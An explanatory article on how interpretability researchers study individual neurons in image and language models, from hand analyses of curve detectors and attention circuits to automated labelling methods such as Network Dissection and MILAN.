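# Automating the study of neurons in deep networks

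## Neurons, circuits and what it means to explain them

A deep neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good. No engineer chooses the weights, and people can't tell why the network gave a particular answer by reading them. Interpretability researchers try to find out why by studying what happens inside a trained network. One of their oldest approaches is to work out what each of the network's small working parts, called neurons, does. They first did this by hand, a few neurons at a time. They have since automated more and more of the work, most recently with AI models that describe neurons, check the descriptions and choose the next experiment.

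### What a neuron computes

Despite the biological name, an artificial neuron is a short piece of arithmetic. It takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through a fixed function, the nonlinearity:

activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The output is the neuron's activation. A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. With weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1, the inputs 3 and 1 give a sum of 4 and an activation of 4. The inputs 1 and 4 give a sum of −3 and an activation of 0. Without the nonlinearity, a deep network would be no more powerful than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum.

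In an image network, neurons in the first layer take in pixels, and neurons in later layers take in the activations of the layer before. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced such connections in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Some of its early neurons, called curve detectors, are active on curved lines at a particular angle. The weights from a simple curve detector to a more sophisticated one form a five-by-five grid, in which the strong positive weights follow the shape of the curve. In later layers, the same kind of connections combine wheel and window detectors into car detectors.

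Language models use a different design, the transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then adds to that vector step by step, and the running total at each token is the residual stream. Each layer has two parts. The first consists of attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. The second is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on each token's vector separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update at layer i as

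r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where r is the residual stream, a the output of the attention heads and m the output of the MLP. After the last layer the model converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores determine how likely each token is to come next.

A transformer's neurons are in the middle of the MLP. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes the MLP in the older GPT-2 models as W_out f(W_in x + b_in) + b_out, where x is a normalised copy of the residual stream and f is GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. Each row of W_in holds one neuron's input weights, which determine when it is active. The matching column of W_out is the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Researchers also explain attention heads and other parts one at a time, and "unit" can refer to any of these.

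### The gated neurons in current models

Newer language models mostly use a more complicated neuron, which multiplies two weighted sums together. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, introduced the version that has become standard, SwiGLU. Leaving out biases, its formula for one neuron is

activation = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x), with Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w · x is the weighted sum of the entries of x, and the neuron adds activation × w_out to the residual stream. Swish, or SiLU, nearly equals z when z is large and positive, and nearly equals zero when z is large and negative. In between, it dips to a minimum of about −0.28.

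A ReLU neuron can never have a negative activation, and a GELU neuron can have only a slightly negative one. A SwiGLU neuron has no such floor, because its second factor, w_in · x, can be any number, positive or negative. When the gate sum is large and positive, the activation takes its sign from that second factor:

| Gate sum (w_gate · x) | Input sum (w_in · x) | Swish of the gate sum | Activation |
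|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3.93 | 11.8 |
| 4 | −3 | 3.93 | −11.8 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.27 | −0.8 |
| −1 | −3 | −0.27 | 0.8 |

Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that the same neuron can therefore add its output vector to the residual stream in one context and subtract it in another. Sometimes the two kinds of context are related. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, whose most negative activations came on passages about the Pacific Northwest and whose most positive ones came on passages mentioning the east coast or the eastern Sierra. Often the two kinds of context are unrelated, and anyone who looks only at the largest positive activations will miss what the neuron does when its activation is negative.

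SwiGLU is more complicated than ReLU, but it improved predictions. In Shazeer's test, with the number of parameters held equal, it reduced log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636. Shazeer offered no explanation, crediting the result to "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that have adopted SwiGLU, and says the theoretical reasons for its success are still poorly understood.

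### How many neurons there are

Two models appear often in this literature. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each, according to *Neuropsychology of AI* (2024), for a total of 307,200. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the width of each MLP as 14,336, for a total of 458,752 neurons. Because each of these Llama neurons can be strongly active in the positive or negative direction, Choi and colleagues described both, producing more than 900,000 descriptions.

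GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B are small models. The largest Llama 3 model has 126 layers of 53,248 neurons each, or about 6.7 million in total. Models have far fewer attention heads than neurons. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024.

### When one neuron has several meanings

The count matters more because many neurons do not stand for one recognisable thing. A polysemantic neuron, for example, responds strongly to several things that seem unrelated. Olah and colleagues describe an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and they checked that it was not responding to some subtle feature that cats and cars share. Polysemantic neurons also make connections harder to interpret, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relations.

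The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Each concept gets a direction in the space of activations, and the directions overlap a little. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that this works only if concepts are sparse, meaning that few are present in any one input, and if the network can tolerate some interference.

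An example with three concepts stored in two numbers shows why sparsity matters. The concepts have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is present, the stored vector is (1, 0). Taking the dot product of this vector with each direction gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, which recovers the concepts exactly. If the first two concepts are both present, the stored vector is (0.5, 0.87), and each reads back at only half strength. The first stored number changes with all three concepts, so someone inspecting it alone would call it polysemantic.

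*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) produced polysemantic neurons in small artificial networks and argued that the same thing probably happens in real ones, but described it as much less certain that the geometry and learning dynamics of its toy networks would carry over. Researchers still disagree about how much superposition large language models contain and whether it makes neurons the wrong thing to study.

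If concepts do lie along overlapping directions, researchers can try to recover those directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a few active entries in a large learned dictionary. Each entry is called a learned feature, and researchers hope it has one meaning where a neuron has several. The reconstruction is never perfect, so the dictionary doesn't capture some of what the original model computes.

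### Circuits, ablation and attribution

A single unit of any kind rarely does much alone. A circuit is a set of connected units that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Olah and colleagues identified the connections from the network's weights. In later work on language models, the connections often depend on the input as well, and a neuron counts as a separate member of the circuit at each token. Software now does much of the searching for circuits.

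The standard way to check whether a unit matters is ablation, which means removing the unit's contribution, running the network again and seeing what changes. The simplest version sets the unit's activation to zero. But the activation may seldom be zero on real text, in which case the damage is partly due to the unusual value. Mean ablation avoids some of this problem by substituting the unit's average activation over a set of texts. Steering, a related experiment, multiplies the activation by some factor instead of removing it.

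Ablating every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B separately would take 458,752 runs for a single input. Attribution takes less computation and estimates how much each unit contributed to an output, usually from gradients. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when the activation changes slightly, and one backward pass yields the gradients for all units. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 higher on "The parents" than on "The parent", and each increase of 1 in its activation raises the score of "are" relative to "is" by 0.3. Its attribution is then 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. This is an estimate because a gradient is exact only for very small changes, and a change of 2 may not be small enough.

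### Four claims about one neuron

Someone who says what a neuron "does" may be describing any of four things. The first two are which inputs activate it, and which earlier units drive it and how. The other two are how its activity changes later layers or the next token, and whether the model depends on it for a task and, if so, for which step.

Imagine a hypothetical neuron in a middle layer of a language model whose input weights combine two signals. One indicates that the current token starts with a capital letter, and the other that an attention head has found "on" and a number up to 31 just before it. Nothing upstream of the neuron distinguishes months from other words. In ordinary text, though, the combination nearly always means a month, so over a large collection of text the neuron's strongest activations all fall on the names of months, in phrases like "on 14 March". "Names of months"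 therefore looks like a good description, but the neuron would be just as active in a fantasy novel whose characters write letters "on 14 Frostfall", and it would not be active at all on "in March".

Suppose the neuron's output vector raises the scores of all four-digit years as the next token. A list of the months that activate the neuron would not reveal this, because another neuron with exactly the same activations might instead lower the score of a second month name. Given the sentence "The United States declared independence on 4 July" to continue, the model normally writes 1776, but with the neuron ablated it writes a comma. If the ablated model is forced to write a year, it still picks 1776, because other neurons supply the year. In this task, the neuron causes the model to write a year but does not help it recall which one. If the model is instead asked which season 14 March falls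 in, with the date written as "on 14 March", the neuron is as active as before, but ablating it does not change the answer.

A real neuron's activations can differ from what its weights suggest. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) examined a neuron in the final layer of the open model OLMo-7B whose output vector closely matches the word "again". Its two input weight vectors both point roughly the opposite way, towards "not again", and are similar to each other, so the gate sum and the input sum should share a sign and the activation should usually be positive. But on about 20 million tokens of text, 67.7% of the activations had a positive gate sum and a negative input sum, which made them negative. In those cases the next word tended to be an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". The link to "again" was clear only when both sums were negative, about 17% of the time. There "again"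 was often the right next word, as after "once", and the neuron made it more likely.

A neuron's role can be just as hard to guess from a description of its inputs. Arora and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?". One of the neurons they found had been automatically described, in effect, as active on the word "is" in sentences about state capitals. Rescaling only that neuron's activation switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state for most of the questions. The neuron evidently helps with the step from Texas to Austin, which a reader could hardly have known from the description alone.

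Much of the early automated work made claims only about which inputs activate a neuron. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* supplied a description for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, but acknowledged that its method could not determine whether a neuron active on full stops was signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or counting sentences. The paper also warned that a description with a high score might fail on unusual text, because it records a correlation, not a mechanism. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, characterise a neuron first by the computations it takes part in, and treat the resemblance among the texts that activate it as secondary. On that view, some neurons that look polysemantic may turn out to do one job.

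## How neurons are studied by hand and why it takes so long

In *Curve Detectors*, one of the most thorough hand studies of neurons in a deep network, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined just ten neurons, the curve detectors in a single layer of InceptionV1. They chose curves because researchers disagreed about what neurons detect. Most accepted that early neurons detect edges, but many doubted that any neuron really detects an ear or a car, and curves are only slightly more complex than edges. Curves are also easy to draw for controlled experiments, and these neurons are close enough to the pixels that a person can trace all their inputs.

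The study defended four claims: the neurons respond to curves themselves rather than to something that tends to accompany curves; they respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures; they have no important second function; and together the ten neurons cover all orientations. No single experiment could support all four claims, so the researchers ran a series.

### What the experiments on curve detectors ruled out

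The study of the curve detectors began with feature visualisation, which adjusts an image's pixels step by step to raise a chosen neuron's activation. This produced curves every time, even with an added term that rewarded variety among the images. Unlike a photograph of a curve, a synthesised image contains only what raised the activation, so the neurons probably aren't responding to something that merely accompanies curves. The consistency of the images also suggests that the neurons don't respond equally strongly to something else, as the cat neuron does to car fronts. But feature visualisation only shows what produces extreme activations, and most of a neuron's activations are much weaker.

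To study weaker activations, the researchers used ImageNet, the photographs InceptionV1 was trained on. Because of the manual labour involved, they concentrated on one neuron, number 379, which was active in 11% of cases. They sampled image patches from its whole range, including the negative sums that the ReLU turns into zeros. The highest activations came from curves at the preferred angle, and weak ones from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Sums near zero mostly came from straight lines, and the most negative ones from curves more than 45 degrees off. If the neuron had a common second use at moderate activations, it should have appeared in this sample.

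Many of the photographs that most strongly activated neuron 379 showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To check, the researchers multiplied the activation of each neuron in the previous layer by the weight connecting it to neuron 379. The neuron's value before the ReLU is the sum of these products plus the bias, so attribution over this one step is exact. They then synthesised an image from the products, which showed that the curves in each photograph had driven the neuron.

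Without seeing the activations, Cammarata also sorted more than 800 patches by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no curve. The labels separated cleanly by activation, though many patches he had not labelled as curves also activated the neuron. Attribution often revealed a faint curve in these patches that he had missed. After hundreds of patches, he was seeing afterimages and could no longer tell faint curves from illusions.

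Strong activations are so rare that, across the whole dataset, neuron 379 would be inactive or only weakly active on most of the patches labelled as curves. The researchers attributed this problem at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves. They proposed weighting each activation level by its size as well as its frequency, so that an activation of 1,000 on one patch in 10,000 counts as much as an activation of 10 on one patch in 100. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's output. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, which is plausible given the faint curves, but almost half of the output still came from patches without a confirmed curve.

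The next experiment rotated photographs and recorded the activations of all ten neurons at each angle, which gives a tuning curve for each neuron. As one neuron's activation fell, the activation of the neuron with the neighbouring orientation rose. This is good evidence that the ten neurons detect rotated versions of the same thing rather than ten different things that happen to be curved.

Photographs don't come with labels for the angle or radius of the curves in them, so the researchers drew their own curves. Some of these drawings produced activations 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. The neurons also tolerated a wide range of radii and responded a little even to straight edges, so they might have been responding to any shape with an edge at the preferred angle. The researchers tested this by drawing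 corners. A corner activated a neuron weakly when either side lined up with the preferred curve and more strongly when both roughly did. As they rounded the corner into an arc, the activation rose further, so a curve excites these neurons more than its edges alone would. The drawings also exposed a weakness, since barely visible changes in angle or curvature could move the activation by several standard deviations.

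### Reading the weights and rebuilding the circuit

All of these experiments compare inputs with activations, so they could miss a trigger that nobody thought to try. Researchers can also look for other triggers in a neuron's incoming weights. Olah and colleagues found that a curve detector's positive weights follow the shape of its curve, that earlier curve detectors with the opposite orientation inhibit it, and that the whole pattern rotates with the neuron's preferred angle. They saw no sign of a second algorithm, although they did not understand the role of many smaller weights. The outgoing connections also made sense, since they lead to neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature.

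The last step was to rebuild the circuit from scratch. Someone can describe an algorithm in words and leave out an essential part without noticing, but a network built from a faulty description probably won't work. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues reported a handmade network whose curve neurons had activations close to the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. Rohin Shah, who summarised the work in the Alignment Newsletter, notes that one of the researchers set the weights without looking at the original network, and that the circuit has about 50,000 parameters. Its first neurons detect simple local edge patterns. Later layers combine these into lines and early curves, and then into full curves. Unlike the original, the rebuilt circuit could not cope with varied colours and textures, so the researchers had captured the core of the algorithm but not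 all of it.

Shah estimates that symmetry reduced how much there was to understand by a factor of about 50, because many of the neurons are rotated copies of one another. It isn't clear that a similar shortcut exists for neurons in language models, and Shah wondered what the equivalent would be.

Even after all this, Olah and colleagues did not rule out that a rare second kind of image also activates the curve detectors. The ten neurons also left gaps in the range of angles they covered. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later applied sparse autoencoders to the same network and found additional curve detectors that fill some of these gaps.

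The researchers expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months. They write that they understood the basics at first glance, and that this is usual for a family of neurons. Most of the effort went into checking their initial idea, which is relevant to how much a quick inspection of many neurons could achieve.

### From ten neurons to a task in GPT-2 Small

Researchers who study language models by hand have often started from a task and worked back to the units responsible for it. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. A model can solve it by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs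 twice and outputting the other. Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 Small gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56 logits.

The researchers traced the computation backwards from the output with a method they named path patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence, but replaced one head's output along chosen routes through the network with that head's output on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. If the lead of "Mary" over "John" shrank, the head had been sending useful information along those routes.

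Three heads directly raised the score of the correct name. An attention head assigns each token so far a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1, and copies information mainly from the tokens with large weights. These three heads gave "Mary" an average weight of 0.59. The researchers guessed that the heads copy whatever name they attend to, and checked this by calculating what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

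The researchers next asked why the name-copying heads attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Using path patching, they found four earlier heads which, when patched, made the name-copying heads attend more to "John". These four heads depended on others that detect that "John" has already appeared. Each stage of the search produced a few new heads, and someone had to look at what they attended to, guess what they were doing and design an experiment to test the guess.

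The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, one of which surprised the researchers. When they removed all three name-copying heads, the correct name's lead fell by only 5%, because heads in this class took over the job. Anyone relying on that ablation alone would have concluded that the three heads hardly mattered.

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit more strictly than was usual in earlier work. When they fixed every head outside the circuit at an average value, it kept 87% of the model's lead for the correct name. But a smaller circuit without the backup heads came at least as close to the full model, so a good score on this test doesn't show that a circuit is complete. They therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared what was left. The two stayed close when the heads were chosen at random. But when they deliberately searched for bad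 cases, they found sets of heads for which the two differed by up to 3.09 logits, nearly as much as the original lead, so the circuit was evidently still missing some of the computation.

The circuit did support a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, mentioning Mary a second time should make it prefer the wrong name more often. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", this rate rose from 0.7% to 23%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%. The researchers conceded that someone could have found this trick without knowing the circuit.

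They also skipped some checks for lack of time. They did not explain the MLPs, where the model's neurons are, although removing all the MLPs after the first layer left the model unable to do the task. In GPT-2 Medium, the next size up, some of the heads that directly affected the output seemed to behave in a more complex way. The task still became a standard test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it, partly because results can be compared with a known circuit.

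### The attempt on a 70-billion-parameter model

GPT-2 Small has about 117 million parameters. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried the same kind of work on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model about 600 times larger. They studied how the model answers multiple-choice questions, especially how it produces the letter of the right answer once it has identified that answer. Smaller versions of Chinchilla can't do this. On a standard set of such questions, the 7-billion-parameter version chose the correct letter 26% of the time, about the same as guessing, while the large one chose it 68% of the time.

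The measuring techniques transferred well. A single run of the model gives the direct effect of every attention head and MLP on the answer, so the researchers did not have to test over 5,000 heads one at a time. Just 45 components, 32 heads and 13 MLPs, accounted for 80% of the direct effect on the correct letter's score. Replacing the outputs of all 45 with those from a question with a different answer was enough to switch most of the model's answers to match. The researchers could also sort the heads into rough groups by their attention patterns. The most interesting were the "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right answer and raise its score.

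It was much harder to say what information these heads use. The researchers suspected something like "the Nth item in a list" and tested this by changing the questions in ways that should not matter if they were right. Replacing line breaks with full stops or semicolons made no real difference. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the simplified version of the heads based on this idea recovered only a third to a half of the effect. Part of what the heads use is apparently specific to the letters A to D. The test with the numbers 1 to 4 as labels was uninformative because Chinchilla itself did badly.

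The researchers could not satisfactorily explain why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects once the rest of the network could react. They identified some of the heads that feed into the correct letter heads, but left most of the earlier circuit unexplored and did not investigate how the model determines the right answer. They treated each MLP as a single block, without looking at its neurons. They called the manual work "very labor intensive" and recommended automating it.

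The measurements were evidently not much harder on the larger model, at least for the last steps of a narrow task. The slow part was the interpretation. Few people have repeated the exercise on a model this large. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a 2026 review, reports that most detailed circuit analyses still concern small models, narrow tasks or synthetic benchmarks.

### Why people had to do it

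Computers already did much of the work in these studies. They found the examples that most activated a neuron, ran the ablations and drew the plots. People were still needed, partly because a neuron can do almost anything and nobody has a complete list of possibilities to check. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found neurons that they had not expected and that confused them at first. These neurons are active where there is fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, apparently to find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) gives the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition, the kind used for hours on a clock. The model used Fourier transforms, where a person would simply carry, and researchers only understood this in retrospect.

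Researchers can grade an image classifier against the labels on the photographs, but nothing in a network's training records what a neuron is for. Published expert explanations are a poor substitute for such labels. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, checked an attention head that earlier researchers had labelled a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. In 150 samples of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. The label may have been reasonable for the sentences the earlier researchers used, but it can't serve as the correct answer when grading other explanations. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that the field has no unified way to evaluate its results, which therefore rest on human interpretation.

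The pattern in a neuron's strongest examples can be misleading, and researchers have no answer key to check it against. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, the ones that activated the neuron most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia sentences, the top examples began with dates and described historical events. In a collection of novels, they had characters pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone with access to only one of these datasets would have had a clear and confident explanation, but each dataset would have led to a different one.

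Neuron 221 was not unusual. Across four datasets, the neurons that the researchers examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each. In control experiments, two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were top examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions (arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons), and 14% of the sets of randomly selected sentences. So top examples do have something in common, but that is no evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit, because the top examples for an arbitrary mixture share a pattern about as often.

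Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences get similar activations and form clusters, and each dataset occupies its own region of activation space. The most extreme sentences in almost any direction therefore tend to come from one cluster and resemble each other, whatever the direction represents. Part of the effect also came from the annotators, some of whom saw patterns much more readily than others. One found 23 patterns in 40 sets of sentences, while another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

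The study covered only 25 neurons, and these were entries in BERT's final output vector for a whole sentence, not neurons inside an MLP. It also found evidence that the directions had some meaning. In a single dataset, for about a quarter of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the activation rose. The trend held in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs, far more than chance would produce. But a reader of top examples cannot tell these lasting relationships from the ones that disappear when the dataset changes. Cammarata and colleagues avoided this problem by looking at the whole range of activations and drawing their own images, which takes far longer than reading ten sentences.

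Someone has to think of a rival explanation before making new inputs to test it. Corners were a useful test only because the researchers had wondered whether curve detectors respond to any edge at the right angle. Labelling the answers with random capital letters was useful for Chinchilla because it separates "the second item" from "the letter B", which ordinary multiple-choice questions never do. The original data usually can't distinguish rival explanations, because they predict the same activations on nearly all of it.

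Finally, somebody has to decide what counts as one concept, a choice that measurement can inform but not make. *Curve Detectors* describes a neuron in the layer after the ten curve detectors that seems to detect upward-facing curves but also responds at two other angles. Judged as a curve detector, it has a confusing second function. But the photographs that activate it contain the tops of cups and pans viewed from an angle, and a tilted circle has curves at several orientations. The researchers decided that the neuron had a single job, detecting tilted circles, and offered it as an example of how subjective interpretation can be. Cammarata makes a similar point in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* about language models, where the share of neurons with one job depends on how many weak activations one counts and on whether, for example, related idioms in two languages are treated as one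 thing.

### Ten minutes per neuron

At ten minutes per neuron, one person would need 51,200 hours to go through all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL by hand. That is about 26 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. The largest Llama 3 model has 6.7 million neurons, which would take about 560 years at the same rate.

A company could hire 26 people and study every neuron in GPT-2 XL in a year, but it would learn little about each one. Ten minutes per neuron is enough to read a few dozen passages in which the neuron is strongly active and write down what they have in common, if anything. In a rating exercise for *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 study by the AI company Anthropic, the rater could form no hypothesis about the typical neuron.

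Even for a neuron with an obvious pattern, the reader would have no time to repeat the search on a second dataset, which is the minimum that the BERT study recommends. There would also be no time to sample the weak and negative activations, write new passages to separate rival explanations, or have a colleague check the result. These steps made the work on the curve detectors take months. Even if one person had done that work in only three months, or 500 hours, each neuron would have taken 50 hours. At that rate, studying every neuron in GPT-2 XL would take more than 7,000 working years, although similarities between neurons would reduce the figure.

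The result would still be only a list of neurons, each with a phrase describing the inputs that activate it. The list would not explain each neuron's role in the network. Every neuron in GPT-2 XL can directly influence every neuron in any later layer through the residual stream, so there are about 46 billion pairs to consider. Most of these connections probably matter very little, but finding the ones that do is a separate job, and Wang and colleagues' account of one simple task did not extend to individual neurons.

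*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes manual inspection as impractical at current model sizes and some automation as necessary, but human judgement as still essential. The open-ended search for a description was the easiest part of that judgement to replace. If researchers list concepts in advance and collect labelled examples of each, a computer can check every neuron against the whole list.

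## Matching neurons to a fixed list of visual concepts

A computer can test whether a neuron matches a concept by comparing where the neuron is active in an image with where people have marked the concept. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used this comparison to automatically label neurons in several image classifiers from a list of about 1,200 visual concepts. Later methods replaced the single concept with a logical formula or a sentence, and eventually stopped needing marked images.

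### Measuring the overlap

The concepts came from Broden, a collection that Bau and colleagues assembled from existing datasets of labelled images. It covers scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several. For example, a pixel on a black cat's leg has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black".

The networks in the study apply each neuron's weights at every position in an image, so one neuron produces a whole grid of activations, its activation map. To label neuron k, the software does the following:

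1. It runs the network on every image and finds the threshold that only 0.5% of the neuron's activations exceed.
2. It enlarges each activation map to the size of the image x and keeps the pixels that reach the threshold. These pixels form the neuron's mask, M_k(x).
3. For every concept c, it compares this mask with L_c(x), the pixels that have the label c.

The score for each pair is the intersection over union, or IoU:

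IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The numerator is the number of pixels in both masks, and the denominator is the number in at least one. Both are totals over all images with labels in the concept's category, such as objects. The neuron counts as a detector of the concept if the score is above 0.04. If several concepts pass this threshold, the neuron gets the label with the highest score.

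Suppose a neuron's masks contain 5,000 pixels, 20,000 pixels are labeled "lamp", and 2,000 pixels are in both groups. The union is 5,000 + 20,000 − 2,000 = 23,000 pixels, and the IoU is 2,000 / 23,000 = 0.087. The neuron passes easily, although 60% of its mask pixels are not labeled "lamp" and 90% of the lamp pixels are outside its masks. With an overlap of 900 pixels, the score would be 0.037 and the neuron would fail.

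The cutoff has to be low because the masks are small. If sky covered 10% of all pixels, a neuron whose mask covered 0.5% of pixels, all of them sky, could score only about 0.5 / 10 = 0.05. Bau and colleagues report that other cutoffs changed how many neurons counted as detectors but not how the networks ranked.

Human raters also looked at the image patches that most activated each neuron in AlexNet, an early image classifier, and judged whether a label described most of them. In the last convolutional layer they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer they accepted 82% of the human labels but only 37% of the automatic ones, because Broden had too few colours and textures to describe what the early neurons detect. These percentages cover only neurons for which raters had already agreed with a human label (194 of the 256 in the last layer),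 so it is unknown how well the method labels harder neurons.

In another experiment, Bau and colleagues tested whether it makes sense to label single neurons. They applied a random rotation to the 256 activations in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which replaces each activation with a mixture of all 256 without losing any information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. In BERT, however, Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns about as often in random mixtures of neurons as in single neurons. The different tests may explain part of the disagreement, since the annotators could accept any pattern they noticed, while Network Dissection requires a match with a concept on its list.

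### Combining concepts, and looking below the top 0.5%

A neuron may detect something that no single label describes. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) kept the masks and the IoU score but searched for formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. There are too many formulas to try them all, so they used a beam search, which repeatedly extends each of the ten best formulas so far with another concept and keeps the ten best results.

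Network Dissection had labelled one neuron in Mu and Andreas's scene classifier "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts, including volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts but excluding football fields, scored 0.17. The neuron evidently detects sports grounds in general. Across the 512 neurons in the layer, the average score rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. Some of that improvement may mean little, since a longer formula has more chances to fit. People also still had to interpret the formulas. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts.

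Some of the formulas also showed what was missing from the list. One neuron's best formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which makes sense only if you notice that all three have vertical rails, a concept Broden has no label for. *Network Dissection* had already acknowledged that a neuron that detects an understandable concept will score badly if the concept isn't on the list. A better search can't fix this. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) replaces the beam search, which can miss the best formula, with one that is certain to find it, but the formula still has to use the labels in the dataset.

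Both methods also ignore 99.5% of a neuron's activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided each neuron's non-zero activations into clusters by strength and searched for a separate formula for each cluster. They found that lowering the threshold changed the kinds of labels they got, and their preliminary experiments indicated that networks use several ranges of activation when making decisions. A label from the top 0.5% is therefore incomplete even when it is accurate. This approach still needs marked images, and La Rosa and colleagues warn that longer formulas can artificially raise IoU.

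### Descriptions in ordinary language

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, dropped the list. Their method, MILAN, starts with the 15 images that most activate a neuron, with the active regions highlighted. Given this set E, it looks for the description d with the highest score:

score(d) = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

Here p(d | E) is the probability that a person would describe these regions with d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d regardless of the neuron. Subtracting the second term penalises vague descriptions. Suppose people would call a neuron's regions "animals" 10% of the time and "grass near animals" 6% of the time, but use "animals" for 5% of all neurons and "grass near animals" for only 0.05%. An ordinary captioning model would choose "animals". With λ = 0.2, the value in the study, "animals"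 scores −1.70 and "grass near animals" scores −1.29, so the more specific description is chosen. With λ = 1, the score is the pointwise mutual information between the description and the images. Hernandez and colleagues used a smaller value because the full penalty also discourages common words such as "the", which makes the descriptions ungrammatical.

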